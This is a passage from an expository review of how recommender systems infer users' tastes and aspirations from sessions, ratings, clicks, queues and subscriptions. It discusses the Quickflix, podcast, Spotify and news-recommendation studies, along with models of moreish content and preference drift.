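There are good reasons to insist on stability. *Re4* (2022) reports that accuracy mostly rose as the number of embeddings went from two to eight on Amazon data, but warns that the extra embeddings may be near-copies of one another or have little to do with the items they are meant to represent. *BACH* (Nguyen, Albert and colleagues, 2026) explains how the copies arise. In the usual training method, each item a user chose updates only the embedding closest to it. An embedding that starts slightly worse gets fewer updates and falls further behind, so a model with eight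 embeddings may be using far fewer. *BACH* also improved accuracy by changing the training rule without changing the number of embeddings, which is another way predictions can improve without any discovery about people's tastes.

Even stable groups needn't match tastes in the everyday sense. If someone watches everything with a favourite actress, their history may split into a group of thrillers and a group of comedies, although a single preference explains both.

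The opposite error, missing a real distinction, is also possible. In *User Persona Identification and New Service Adaptation Recommendation*, Tabari, Swamy and Gangadharaiah (2023) started with seven types of website user defined by an earlier survey. They trained a language model on millions of browsing sessions, then sorted the sessions into groups and found that four groups fitted best. Two of the seven types fell into the same group, and two others matched none, apparently because the sessions contained too little evidence of them. These were differences between people, and some of the survey's distinctions may have been artificial. But a system could miss a minor taste like Ruth's in the same way, because it would have only two lectures a month as evidence.

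### The same sessions from opposite causes

Even if the tastes are real and the service knows them, it still has to work out whether Ruth's long sessions are good for her. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a complete record of session lengths isn't enough to determine this.

The length of a session is the sum of two waits, counted in items, minus one because both include the last item the user wanted. The first wait lasts until her reflective self has had enough and depends on the span $q$. The second lasts until an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self and depends on the moreishness $p$. Each wait follows a geometric distribution, which describes the number of independent tries needed to get the first success.

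Since the order of addition doesn't matter, swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. This is a direct consequence of the way the model divides a session, and its effect on Ruth can be large. With $W = 1$ and $v = 4$:

| | Long-span feed | Moreish feed |
|---|---|---|
| Span $q$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness $p$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average items per session | 6 | 6 |
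| Sessions with only one item | 10% | 10% |
| Sessions with more than ten items | 14% | 14% |
| Items she wanted, on average | 5 | 2 |
| Ruth's utility | 14 | 2 |

Collecting more session lengths wouldn't help, because both feeds produce the same distribution of lengths. The value $v$ is even harder to infer, because it doesn't affect session length once she opens the app.

Her decision to open the feed is more informative. Suppose the value of her outside option, $W$, varies from evening to evening, and she knows it before she decides. She opens the long-span feed whenever $W$ is below 3.33, but the moreish feed only when $W$ is below 1.33. We can also calculate her utility from the cutoff, by multiplying the average session length by the difference between the cutoff and $W$. At $W = 1$, her utility is 6 × 2.33 = 14 for the long-span feed and 6 × 0.33 = 2 for the moreish feed.

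A service doesn't know what Ruth's other plans are worth, and the calculation assumes she foresees the overrun correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a rougher check: tracking how many people visit, or how often, alongside how long they stay. If a change to the feed makes sessions longer but drives some users away, the new content is probably moreish.

Behaviour within a session can also help if the service interrupts it. Suppose the app inserts a break just before one of the items Ruth would otherwise have watched, chosen at random from all but the first, and that the break always returns control to her reflective self. She would leave at 20 per cent of the breaks in the long-span feed and at 80 per cent in the moreish one. The same logic applies to autoplay. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform turns autoplay on, and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than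 viewing of educational science, which suggests that the gossip is more moreish. But they add that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about what the feature does to people, which data alone can't supply.

### Asking about satisfaction

Surveys are the most direct way to tell the feeds apart. If the service asks Ruth how much she wanted to watch, her answers will average 5 items for one feed and 2 for the other, compared with the 6 she watched.

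A service that asks only for a satisfaction score after each session can still learn something by comparing the scores of short and long sessions. In Theorem 5.1, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the score as a measure of that session's utility $S$ and calculate its average for sessions of length $t$. When $p$ and $q$ differ, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid T = t] = v\left(\frac{t\,\beta^{t}}{\beta^{t}-1} - \frac{1}{\beta-1}\right) - Wt, \qquad \beta = \frac{q}{p}$$

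where the bracket is the expected number of items she wanted out of the $t$ she watched. When $p$ and $q$ are equal, the bracket becomes $(t+1)/2$. For the two feeds above, the formula gives:

| Items in the session | Utility, long-span feed | Utility, moreish feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 29.5 | −1.5 |

According to the theorem, the pattern depends on which of $p$ and $q$ is larger, and on whether an item is worth more than twice the outside option:

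- If $q$ is larger than $p$, satisfaction rises with length once sessions are long enough. If $v$ is also more than $2W$, it rises from the start.
- If $q$ is smaller than $p$, satisfaction falls with length once sessions are long enough. If $v$ is also less than $2W$, it falls from the start.
- If $q$ and $p$ are equal, satisfaction rises with length when $v$ is more than $2W$, and otherwise doesn't.

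Very long sessions usually get their length from whichever of the two waits tends to be longer. The extra items are mostly ones she wanted when $q$ is larger, and mostly overrun when $p$ is larger. Satisfaction that first rises and then falls, as on the moreish feed, is a sign that the content is both valuable and moreish, in which case the platform might help people to stop.

The wording of the survey question matters because the theorem is about utility after subtracting the outside option. If Ruth reports only how much she enjoyed the videos, without accounting for what else she could have done with the evening, her answer for the moreish feed would rise from 4 after one item to 10.5 after twelve, and the survey would not show the decline. "Was this a good use of your time?" is therefore closer to the right question than "Did you enjoy this?"

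Surveys also produce far less data than logs do, and few sessions are very long, though those are the most informative. Combining different users' answers could also mislead. If the people with the longest sessions also like the app most, satisfaction could appear to rise with session length even though each person is less satisfied after their own longest sessions. It is safer to compare sessions from the same user.

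### One person or two

Everything so far assumes that the account belongs to one person. In *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012) tried to find shared accounts from film ratings alone. They describe each film by features learned from everybody's ratings, and assume that a person's rating is roughly a weighted sum of these features plus a constant, with weights and a constant specific to that person. If we plot each film as a point whose coordinates are its features and its rating, one person's films lie close to a plane. Two people with different weights or constants produce two planes, and finding them is called subspace clustering.

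The version that worked best for detecting shared accounts goes back and forth between films and formulas:

1. Assign each film on the account to person 1 or person 2 at random.
2. Find the formula that best predicts each person's ratings.
3. Move each film to the person whose formula predicts its rating better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Two formulas nearly always fit better than one because they have twice as many adjustable numbers, so the method classifies an account as shared only if the improvement in fit exceeds a threshold.

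To validate the method, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset that recorded who lived with whom. They merged the ratings of the two people in each of 272 households and mixed these merged accounts with the 544 individual ones. The method scored a merged account higher than an individual one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could pick out about 70 per cent of the merged accounts, but about 40 per cent of the accounts it picked were individual ones. A third of the accounts in this test were merged. If only a tenth were shared and the error rates stayed the same, about three quarters of the accounts it picked would belong to one person.

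Working out who rated which film was harder. As a benchmark, the researchers split single users' ratings at random between two imaginary people and recorded how well the method recovered the split. In the real households, the method beat that benchmark convincingly in only 41 per cent of cases. It failed mostly where the two people had similar tastes.

The Netflix figures are much better, at 98 per cent compared with 77, but the test was easier. Zhang and colleagues made 300 artificial households by pairing randomly chosen users, who are likely to differ more than people who live together. They picked those users from accounts that their method had already classified as belonging to one person, so its success in recognising them as individuals is partly circular.

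They then applied the method to 54,390 Netflix accounts that had each rated more than 500 films. With a standard statistical penalty for extra parameters, they labelled 17,558 of the accounts as shared. With a more cautious rule that selected only accounts with an unusually large improvement, they labelled 4,072. Nobody knows how many accounts in either group were actually shared, because the data don't record who was watching.

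One person with two tastes could certainly set off this test, though having two tastes isn't enough. If Omar gives 5 stars to every thriller and lecture and 3 to everything else, a single linear formula fits him perfectly. But suppose the ratings on an account look like this:

| | Violent | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 5 | 1 |
| Documentaries | 1 | 5 |

The best a single formula with one weight for violence and one for documentaries can do is predict 3 for every film. Two formulas, one that rewards violence and one that penalises it, fit the ratings exactly. These ratings could come from a couple, one who watches thrillers and prefers violent ones and one who watches documentaries and prefers gentle ones. They could also come from Omar alone, if he enjoys violence in fiction but can't bear it when it is real.

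The researchers looked at some of the accounts that both rules had labelled as shared. On one of them, half of the eight films most clearly belonging to "user 1" were children's and family films, and half of those belonging to "user 2" were dramas. They took this to suggest a child and an adult, which is reasonable, but a parent who chooses the films for family night would leave much the same ratings.

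For recommending films, it may not matter much whether an account has one user or several. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving each of the account's users an equal part of the list, which would also serve one person with two compatible tastes. The distinction matters more if the tastes conflict, because it would be a mistake to attribute one side of Ruth's ambivalence to her husband.

### What the user never saw

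If Ruth has played nothing from a genre, a log of plays doesn't show whether she dislikes it or the service has never shown it to her. Play counts can also mislead for genres she has been shown. If the service showed her 200 thrillers and 20 lectures last month, and she played 20 thrillers and 2 lectures, she played ten times as many thrillers but the same share of each genre, 10%.

A recommender can create such gaps without anyone intending it. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that a single embedding can't be close to two items that are far apart, so some combinations may never appear together in anyone's recommendations. For example, if a user has one embedding of positive numbers, Omar's true-crime documentary always outranks either the thrillers or the lectures, so a list of two could never contain one thriller and one lecture.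 Giving each user several embeddings can remove this limit. If every item is ranked first by some possible embedding, a user with as many embeddings as there are places on the list can be shown any combination of items. Logs from a single-embedding recommender are therefore a poor place to look for people who combine distant tastes.

The most detailed comparison of what people ask for, what a service recommends and what they click comes from a mobile news app, where users choose their favourite news categories when they join and can change them later. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analysed the app's logs from January to June 2026, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

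Users' declared interests carry some information about what they click, but not much. For 698 users with both a profile and usable clicks, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests 77 per cent of the time. Much of this agreement would happen by chance, because most people click on the same popular categories. When Park shuffled the declared interests between users, the figure was still 62 per cent. The match was weaker for a user's three most-clicked categories. On average, the categories shared by this top three and the declared interests made up only 23 per cent of all the categories in either group, against 16 per cent after shuffling.

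Of 11,440 clicks made on days when the user had a logged recommendation list, only 11.3 per cent were on articles in that list. If the lists had been drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day, the figure would have been 9.1 per cent. The difference is small but probably real. About 65 per cent of all clicks came through headline sections, and others came through category pages, the home feed and the newsroom pages.

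Clicks were also much narrower than recommendations. The biggest category accounted for 37 per cent of recommended items and 69 per cent of clicks. A handful of clicks will look narrower than a long list of recommendations even if the user picks at random, so this difference alone doesn't show that readers reject the variety the app offers. After Park cut each user's recommendations down to the number of clicks, one measure of variety showed almost no difference among people with at least ten clicks. A measure of concentration (the sum of the squared shares of each category) still showed a gap of 0.08 among the 251 users with the fullest records, which is about the difference between splitting clicks 50/50 between two categories and splitting them 70/30.

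Gaps in the logging limit what anyone can conclude about why clicks and declared interests differ. The app recorded which lists it generated, but not whether an article appeared on the user's screen or whether a click came before or after that day's list. Someone who clicked on an article may not have read it. The profiles contain only each user's latest preferences, so if someone chose "science" in January and switched to "sport" in June, her science clicks from the spring would seem to contradict her declared interest. The third of users whose clicks differed most from their declared interests had a median of only two clicks, so many of the apparent contradictions are based on very little data.

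The mismatch could mean that people click on one kind of news while wishing for another. But a big story on the headline page would produce the same pattern, and so would a profile that its owner filled in hastily and forgot.

### Tastes that change and tastes that take turns

Suppose Omar watches thrillers from January to March and lectures from April to June. He may have lost interest in thrillers, or he may watch them every winter. Six months of data can't show whether the change is permanent or seasonal. *GemiRec* reports that earlier multi-interest models, which are meant to find several tastes in one user, are weak at following interests as they change, so they offer little help here.

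Several choices from the same page provide a narrower kind of evidence. *MIMA* treats items that a shopper clicks within a single request as signs of interests that are active at the same time. If Omar opens a thriller and a lecture from the same screen, one taste hasn't replaced the other. But the model always assigns each of those clicks to a different interest. If he clicks on three nearly identical thrillers, it will train three interests on them, so the number of interests it assigns him is not evidence of how many he has.

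The recommendations may also be changing the taste that the service is trying to measure. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user whose preferences move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. Her preferences are an embedding $p_t$ of length 1 (this $p$ has nothing to do with moreishness), and after the service recommends an item with embedding $q$, they become

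$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q)\,q}{\lVert p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q)\,q \rVert}$$

where $\eta$ sets how easily she is swayed. Let Omar start at (0.8, 0.6), fairly keen on both thrillers and lectures, with $\eta$ at 0.1. After ten thrillers in a row he is at (0.96, 0.28). His liking for lectures has more than halved, although he hasn't seen a single one in the meantime.

The service's own figures would look excellent throughout, because his liking for thrillers has risen from 0.8 to 0.96. Dean and Morgenstern prove that in their model a recommender can easily score well by finding any item the user likes at all and repeating it. Rising ratings therefore don't prove that the service discovered what he originally wanted. Dean and Morgenstern also give conditions under which a service can work out users' original preferences from their reactions, and show that a service that knows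 those preferences can hold them roughly steady with a suitable mixture of items.

The model gives each user a single embedding and does not account for boredom, though Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire of very similar content. If boredom is the stronger force, a long run of thrillers would push Omar towards lectures, and a long run of lectures would push him back. His log would then alternate between the two because of how the feed was arranged, though he might have been happy with a steady mixture.

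### Data that would separate the explanations

Resolving some of these ambiguities requires records that services could keep but often don't, while resolving others requires the service to deliberately change what it shows.

| Competing explanations | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|
| Several tastes, or a bigger model | Enough sessions per user to find the groups in one half and check them in the other, with models of equal size |
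| A session she wanted, or an overrun | Breaks at random points, how often she returns, and a survey that asks whether the time was well spent |
| One person, or two | Separate profiles, simultaneous viewing on two devices, or a sample of accounts that say who is watching |
| Disliked it, or never saw it | A record of everything that appeared on screen and where, including some items placed at random |
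| A change of taste, or alternation | Several full cycles of data, dated changes to stated interests, and both kinds of item on offer throughout |

Park asks for several of these records, namely dated changes to preferences, a log of what users saw on every part of the app, and measures of how long and how far they read.

Random placement is especially useful because it makes what Ruth sees now independent of what she did before. The service could put a lecture at the top of her screen on one randomly chosen evening in ten and compare those evenings with the rest. If she played a lecture on a third of those evenings and almost never on the others, poor placement would explain much of the shortage of lectures in her log.

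But she might also ignore the lecture every time. She might have no real interest in lectures, or she might want to watch them but give in to a thriller whenever one is available. On those evenings, the log would be the same either way. To tell the difference, the service needs evidence of what she wanted before she chose, such as a list she saved in advance or her answer to a question.

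## Field studies of film rentals and podcasts

Customers of a DVD rental service make a list of this kind. They pick films days or weeks before they can watch them, and later decide each evening which of the discs at home to watch. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) compared the two decisions among customers of Quickflix, then the second largest online DVD rental company in Australia.

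These customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at home, with no late fees. Each customer ranked the films she wanted in a queue, and whenever she returned a disc, Quickflix posted the highest-ranked film available. The records cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006. On average, customers kept a film for 12 days.

### Scoring the films

To find out which films were "shoulds", the researchers asked 145 American volunteers to rate 60 randomly chosen films each from 1 to 7, once as a "should" and once as a "want". Each film's score was its average "should" rating minus its average "want" rating. Only 500 of the rated films were in the Quickflix catalogue, so the researchers worked out how the score depended on genre, age rating, year and other features, and used this to predict scores for all 17,258 films. Being a documentary added 1.9 points, while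 being a comedy subtracted 0.8 and being a horror film subtracted 1.0. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, had the highest score.

These scores are rough. Individual raters often disagreed, although the average of eight or nine of them was reasonably reliable, and the film's features explained only 44 per cent of the variation. Errors like these usually make measured effects smaller, so the true effects may be larger.

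The raters also didn't know the people renting the films, so they may have labeled a film a "should" when the customer saw it as pure pleasure, as a military history enthusiast might see *Kokoda Frontline*. But customers had put every film in the data in their own queues, which makes it more likely that they aspired to watch the "should" films than the ratings alone would suggest.

### Longer on the shelf, and watched out of order

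The researchers compared each customer's rentals with one another. Customers kept a film that scored one standard deviation higher on the "should" side 2 per cent longer, or about six hours on an average rental. For films at the two extremes, the researchers estimate that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*.

With 100,000 rentals, even a weak relationship is statistically clear, and this one is weak. When Milkman and colleagues fitted it separately for each customer, 55 per cent of customers kept their "should" films longer, compared with the 50 per cent they would expect by chance. (Most customers had only a couple of dozen rentals, so some who really did put off their documentaries would have ended up in the other 45 per cent.)

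The order of returns is more direct evidence of a changed preference. The researchers found 11,964 cases in which a customer rented two films in succession, had ranked the first higher in her queue, and probably had both at home at once. They counted a reversal if she returned the second film first. Reversals occurred in 13.3 per cent of cases when the first film was more of a "should" than the second, and in 11.3 per cent when it was more of a "want". After they adjusted for differences between customers and for film length, the gap was 1.3 percentage points.

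This conflict does not explain most of the reversals. If the pairs that began with a "should" had reversed at the lower rate, there would have been about 120 fewer reversals out of 1,478.

Reversals probably undercount the conflict, for two reasons. In some pairs, the customer had already watched the first film when the second arrived, so she had no chance to change her mind. A person can also be present-biased without ever reversing. In the earlier example, Ruth ranked a lecture (worth 2 at once and 8 later) above a thriller (6 and then 1) when she chose in advance. On the night, the lecture is worth 2 + 8β to her and the thriller 6 + β, so she switches to the thriller only if β is below 4/7, or about 0.57. With a β of 0.7, she would still be considerably present-biased, but she would watch the lecture first and her returns would show no reversal.

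### Procrastination, or waiting for a free evening

Milkman and colleagues attribute both patterns to present bias, but a documentary might sit on the shelf for other reasons.

The simplest alternative explanation for the delays is that a long film needs a free evening. But length seems to matter little, since an extra hour of running time went with a delay of less than 1 per cent, and the main estimates already allow for it. The study didn't test whether some films, whatever their length, need a more alert viewer. The genre estimates make explanations based on alertness hard to dismiss. Foreign films stayed out about 5 per cent longer than otherwise similar films, perhaps because tired people don't want to read subtitles late at night. Music films stayed out about 3.5 per cent longer, although raters had scored them as roughly neutral. Documentaries, which raters had scored as the strongest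 "shoulds" of any genre, stayed out only 1 per cent longer, which could be chance. Across all the features of a film, those that raised its "should" score tended to keep it out longer, but the correlation was moderate (0.53).

Another possibility is that people are seldom in the mood for a serious film but like to have one at home for when they are, in which case holding on to it would be sensible. Milkman and colleagues reply that a sensible habit shouldn't fade with experience, as this one did. Each standard deviation on the "should" scale added 2.1 per cent to the holding time for a customer with an average number of rentals since the start of the year, but about 1.3 per cent for a customer with one standard deviation more rentals. Customers' choices became, if anything, slightly more highbrow with experience, so the habit didn't fade because they gave up on serious films. The effect of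 experience on reversals went in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

I would not rely heavily on the learning result, because people who rent a lot may differ from the start from people who rent a little. Following each customer over time avoids that problem. Among 1,900 customers with more than 20 rentals each, the tendency to hold "should" films longer shrank with experience for 51.4 per cent. The paper reports this as significant, but by an ordinary binomial test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The tendency did fade faster among the newest customers, which is consistent with learning. But they may have learned to plan better without becoming any less impulsive. For example, someone who knows that her Sundays are quiet can arrange for the documentary to arrive on Saturday.

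The researchers also considered whether people keep "should" films longer because they like them more, perhaps to watch twice or lend to friends. This seems unlikely, because "should" films were less popular than others and the main result got stronger when the researchers looked only at the 200 most popular titles. They then surveyed 121 DVD renters who had returned a "should" film after a "want" film they had rented later. About 65 per cent said the "want" film was more appealing at the time, 31 per cent said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood, and 4 per cent said they held on to the "should" film because they liked it so much. The survey offered only these three answers, which left out other explanations. For example, if one partner in a couple fills the queue with documentaries and the other picks the film on Friday night, their discs could come back in reverse order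 without either of them changing their mind.

Present bias is still a good explanation for at least part of the pattern, because laboratory studies of film choice also found it. But the Quickflix data are much better evidence of a mild tendency across a large population than of present bias in any one customer.

### Queues, saves and subscriptions as signs of aspiration

A queue is worth taking seriously because it records choices for later, which present bias doesn't distort the way it distorts a choice for tonight. A service that logs both queues and plays has two rankings of the same items by the same person, which it can't get from plays alone.

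The Quickflix queue was an unusually good record of this kind because customers had a reason not to fill it with films they would never watch. They could have only three films at home at a time, and an unwatched documentary took up one of those places until they sent it back. Saving a video on a streaming service displaces nothing, so Ruth's dozen saved lectures could be a plan or a dozen moments of good intentions. Recommenders don't necessarily treat saving as a special kind of choice, and Pinterest's groups saves with clicks.

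Podcast subscriptions fall somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues chose to study podcasts partly because people subscribe to the channels they plan to hear, and then play episodes as they come out. A subscription is therefore a decision about future listening, but it may also just be a way to easily find a show that someone already plays every day.

*Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* describes a podcast platform with millions of users that deployed one recommender trained on subscriptions and another trained on plays. People consumed substantially different things depending on which recommender they had. How they engaged with a podcast depended on its type, and optimising for plays could favour certain types of show, disadvantage some categories and undermine users' aspirational interests. The paper also used calibration to show that a more balanced list could help serve a user's different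 interests.

The two signals would differ somewhat even without any inner conflict, because a log of plays counts every episode. If Ruth plays every episode of a weekday news podcast and a monthly history podcast, her log shows about 22 news plays and 1 history play a month, but she has one subscription to each.

Subscriptions have the opposite weakness, since they can continue after the user has lost interest. If Ruth subscribed to an Italian course in January and hasn't played it since March, her record doesn't show whether she still wishes she were learning Italian or has happily given it up. The service could learn more by asking her every few months which subscriptions she wants to keep, or by putting the next Italian lesson at the top of her screen on a few random mornings. If she keeps the course and plays the lessons, her wish to learn Italian would deserve some weight. If she keeps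 it but still doesn't play them, she might need easier lessons.

### Starting from stated intentions

Yang and colleagues asked people directly what they wanted to hear. They recruited 105 undergraduates in New York City, 99 of whom completed the study, and gave each a half-hour introduction by video. The students chose up to eight general podcast topics they wanted to listen to and could add narrower ones they aspired to. Each student then subscribed to up to ten channels from a ranked list.

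Half of the students got a list ranked by popularity. For the rest, the software scored each channel by counting how many of its topics the student had ticked, and added a point if its main topic was among them. If Ruth had ticked history and science, a channel labelled "history" and "comedy" would score 2 with history as its main topic and 1 with comedy.

Everyone then used a podcast app for four weeks. The researchers measured how closely each student's subscriptions matched the ticked topics. They calculated the share of each channel's topics that the student had ticked (a half, in Ruth's example) and averaged it over channels. For listening, they weighted the average by time. Compared with the popularity list, the list built on intentions raised this match by 72.1 per cent for subscriptions made at the introduction, 36.5 per cent for those made in the field, and 24.9 per cent for listening.

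These are relative increases in a share. If the match had been 50 per cent with the popularity list in all three cases, it would have been about 86, 68 and 62 per cent with the other list. The students averaged about four and a half hours of listening over the four weeks, with no significant difference between groups, so a company that measured only total listening would have concluded that the choice of list made no difference.

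The figure of 72.1 per cent is the least surprising, because the software ranked channels by nearly the same measure that the researchers used to judge the result. But it does show how much a subscription depends on the list the user sees. Students who saw popular channels first subscribed to channels that matched their chosen topics much less well, even though they had ticked those topics only minutes earlier. A subscription to a channel near the top of a popularity chart is therefore weaker evidence of aspiration than a subscription to one the user had to look for.

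The later figures are more impressive, since students could subscribe to and play whatever they liked. But the app came loaded with the channels they had chosen at the start, and part of the lasting difference may come from students sticking with what was already there. That inertia may help someone who struggles to act on her intentions, because she only has to make one good decision in advance.

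It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from intentions moving choices towards the ticked topics, and how much from popular channels moving them away. A group with an alphabetical or random list would have helped to separate the two effects. Ticking a topic is also not the same as aspiring to it. A student who loved comedy, ticked it and subscribed to three comedy channels would count as a perfect match, even though there was no gap between wish and behaviour for the recommender to close.

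During the four weeks, Yang and colleagues ran a second comparison. For half of the students, the app's home page listed new episodes only from channels they subscribed to. For the other half, it also included episodes from five other channels that a collaborative filter predicted they would like. Adding these episodes raised the share of listening that went to unsubscribed channels by 127.5 per cent, but had no significant effect on how well listening matched the topics students had ticked as interests.

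This is only partly reassuring, because with about 25 students in each of the four combinations, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The collaborative filter also based its suggestions on subscriptions, not listening time, and the researchers didn't retrain it during the study. The experiment therefore couldn't test the concern that a system which keeps learning from engagement will gradually displace aspirational content.

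Students' satisfaction depended on the combination of the two treatments. The mixed page made students who had started from their intentions more satisfied, but made those who had started from the popularity list less satisfied. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra recommendations reinforced long-term interests in the first group and ignored them in the second, or that students trusted suggestions more easily when they could see the connection with what they had asked for. The filter's suggestions may also have been worse for the popularity group, because it relied only on each student's subscriptions, and ten channels that everybody likes are weak evidence of one student's tastes.

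### Recommending shows that people come back to

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender at Spotify that ignores stated intentions but looks much further ahead than the next play. Its reward is the number of days over about two months on which the user listens to the recommended show at all. For a show that the user has never tried, the recommender calculates

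$$\text{score} = P(\text{she tries it}) \times (1 + \text{expected later days of listening})$$

Spotify already had a model for the probability that a listener would try a show. To predict how many days listeners would return after that, which the researchers call the show's stickiness, they took people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier and counted how many of the following 59 days each had returned to it. They then fitted a new embedding for the show so that its product with each listener's existing embedding came as close as possible to that listener's count. Each show then has one embedding for how likely people are to try it and another for how likely they are to stay. Spotify can observe both trying and staying directly, unlike temptation and enrichment.

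The two can favour very different shows. With invented figures for Ruth:

| Show | Chance she tries it | Expected later days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity interviews | 12% | 1 | 0.24 |
| Weekly history lecture | 6% | 6 | 0.42 |
| Daily gossip | 5% | 25 | 1.30 |

A recommender that ranks podcasts only by the chance of a first play picks the interviews. Ranking them by listening on later days puts the lecture above the interviews, but it puts the gossip show above both.

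Maystre and colleagues first tested the system on a banner at the top of Spotify's home screen. Each user received one recommendation from a set of Spotify-exclusive shows picked by editors. For 37 per cent of users, the old and new methods chose the same show. Among the others, the new method reduced the number of people who tried the recommendation, but over 60 days it raised the number of days people listened to the recommended show by 32 per cent and the minutes they spent on it by 81 per cent. The median rose by a similar amount, so a few heavy listeners can't account for the gain.

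The shows that people are most likely to try are therefore often not the ones they keep listening to. This is good evidence that a single play is a poor guide to lasting interest, and it comes from large-scale random assignment rather than a model's assumptions.

A longer test, lasting nine weeks, covered a row of podcast recommendations near the top of the home screen, with tens of thousands of eligible shows. By the eighth week, people who got the long-term recommendations were spending 1.7 per cent more time listening to podcasts across the whole app. The number who had discovered at least one lasting show (one they played on three or more days, for at least two hours in total) was 5.4 per cent higher. These effects took weeks to build, so a short test would have underestimated them.

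A lasting habit is better evidence of an aspiration than a click is, because the listener has to choose the show again on many different days, often without seeing the original recommendation. But repeated impulses can produce the same record, a problem that also arises in theoretical work on return visits. Maystre and colleagues treat returning as a sign of satisfaction, but they didn't ask listeners whether they were glad they had the habit.

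Counting days also favours frequent, ongoing shows. Someone who plays each episode of a weekly programme on the day it appears can reach only eight or nine days in 60, however much she values it, while a five-minute daily bulletin can reach 60. A ten-part course that she finishes in a fortnight adds at most ten days, although finishing it may be what she hoped for. Spotify could compare each show with others on the same schedule, or count the share of available episodes that a listener completes. Either measure would be fairer to lectures, but would not show whether she wanted to be someone who listens to them.

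The formula also gives a recommendation full credit for listening that it takes from another show. If Ruth starts playing the gossip podcast during the half-hour she used to spend on history, the formula counts her new listening without subtracting what she gave up. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such effects, but point out that total podcast listening went up, so the new shows can't only have replaced old ones. Total listening could still rise, though, even if gossip podcasts replaced history podcasts.

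The researchers had a practical reason for looking at one show at a time. Total podcast listening varies so much for other reasons that, even with 2.56 million users, they couldn't distinguish the old and new banner policies by their effect on it. They estimate that doing so would take more than 120,000 times as much data as their own method. It would presumably be even harder to tell from a log whether Ruth is happier with how she spends her evenings, though a survey could detect this fairly easily.

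### How the four studies fit together

The percentages in these results are not comparable because they measure different things. The 2 per cent at Quickflix is a difference in how long people kept a film, the 72.1 per cent is a rise in how well subscriptions matched a list of topics, and the 81 per cent is an increase in listening to a single show. In a different test, where Spotify measured all podcast listening, the increase was 1.7 per cent. None of these figures measures how much people's choices conflict with what they wish they chose.

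The studies point to different sources of the problem. Quickflix customers could play any disc they had at home equally easily, so no on-screen ranking caused them to put off the documentary. If present bias explains the delays, some of the conflict comes from users themselves and would remain however carefully a recommender's designers chose the training signal. In the podcast studies, the service had its own effect, because the list students saw changed what they subscribed to and the signal a model learned from changed what people listened to.

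*Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* offers the most direct support for the claim that learning from engagement underweights aspirational content, because it compares recommenders in production and reports that optimising for plays harms aspirational interests. The strength of that support depends on how well subscriptions represent aspirations, and the experience of Yang and colleagues suggests caution. Maystre and colleagues provide some evidence against the claim, since a recommender can learn entirely from behaviour and still be much less short-sighted than one that optimises for the next play.

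The older results also come from services that worked differently from today's. Quickflix charged a flat fee and paid the postage, so it saved money when a film sat unwatched in a customer's home. Streaming has since removed the wait between choosing and watching, so many people can ignore the saved list. Podcast recommenders have changed too. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that listeners have a stable set of favourite shows and an intent that changes over time. That addresses occasions and drift, which are different from a wish that a listener keeps failing to act on. A Spotify Research model for podcast advertisements and promotions predicts streams, clicks, likes and follows separately. A designer could use such a model to give follows more weight than streams, although the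 live results reported with it mainly concern getting more streams at a lower cost.

The obvious next study would combine the earlier studies' methods. A platform could ask new users what they hope to listen to, as Yang and colleagues did, and ask separately what they already enjoy, so that a love of comedy isn't mistaken for an aspiration. It could then randomly assign them to recommenders that learn from plays, from subscriptions or from the days on which users return, follow them for several months, and ask at the end whether they were glad they had listened to what they did. Spotify already runs tests on tens of millions of people, so it would mainly need to add two short questionnaires.

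## Randomised experiments on actual and ideal preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran a much shorter study of this kind, with news articles instead of podcasts. They built one recommender for what people actually want to read and another for what they would ideally want to read, then randomly assigned people to one of the two and asked what they thought of its choice.

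### Measuring an ideal preference

To train the software, the researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also used sliders to show how likely they were to read it now and how likely they were to save it for later.

The team reserved ten of the articles to use as recommendations, choosing them by how far people's actual and ideal answers differed. For each of the ten, they trained two random forests, which are models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. One predicted a person's actual preference and the other their ideal preference, both from the person's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles. New participants therefore never had to describe their ideals.

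The predictions were rough, with an average error of about 25 points. The software's top-ranked article was among the person's real top three at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random guess. But three details of the training data affect how we should interpret the main experiment.

First, the "actual" recommender learned from what people said they actually wanted, which is also a stated preference. A recommender trained on clicks might choose quite different articles.

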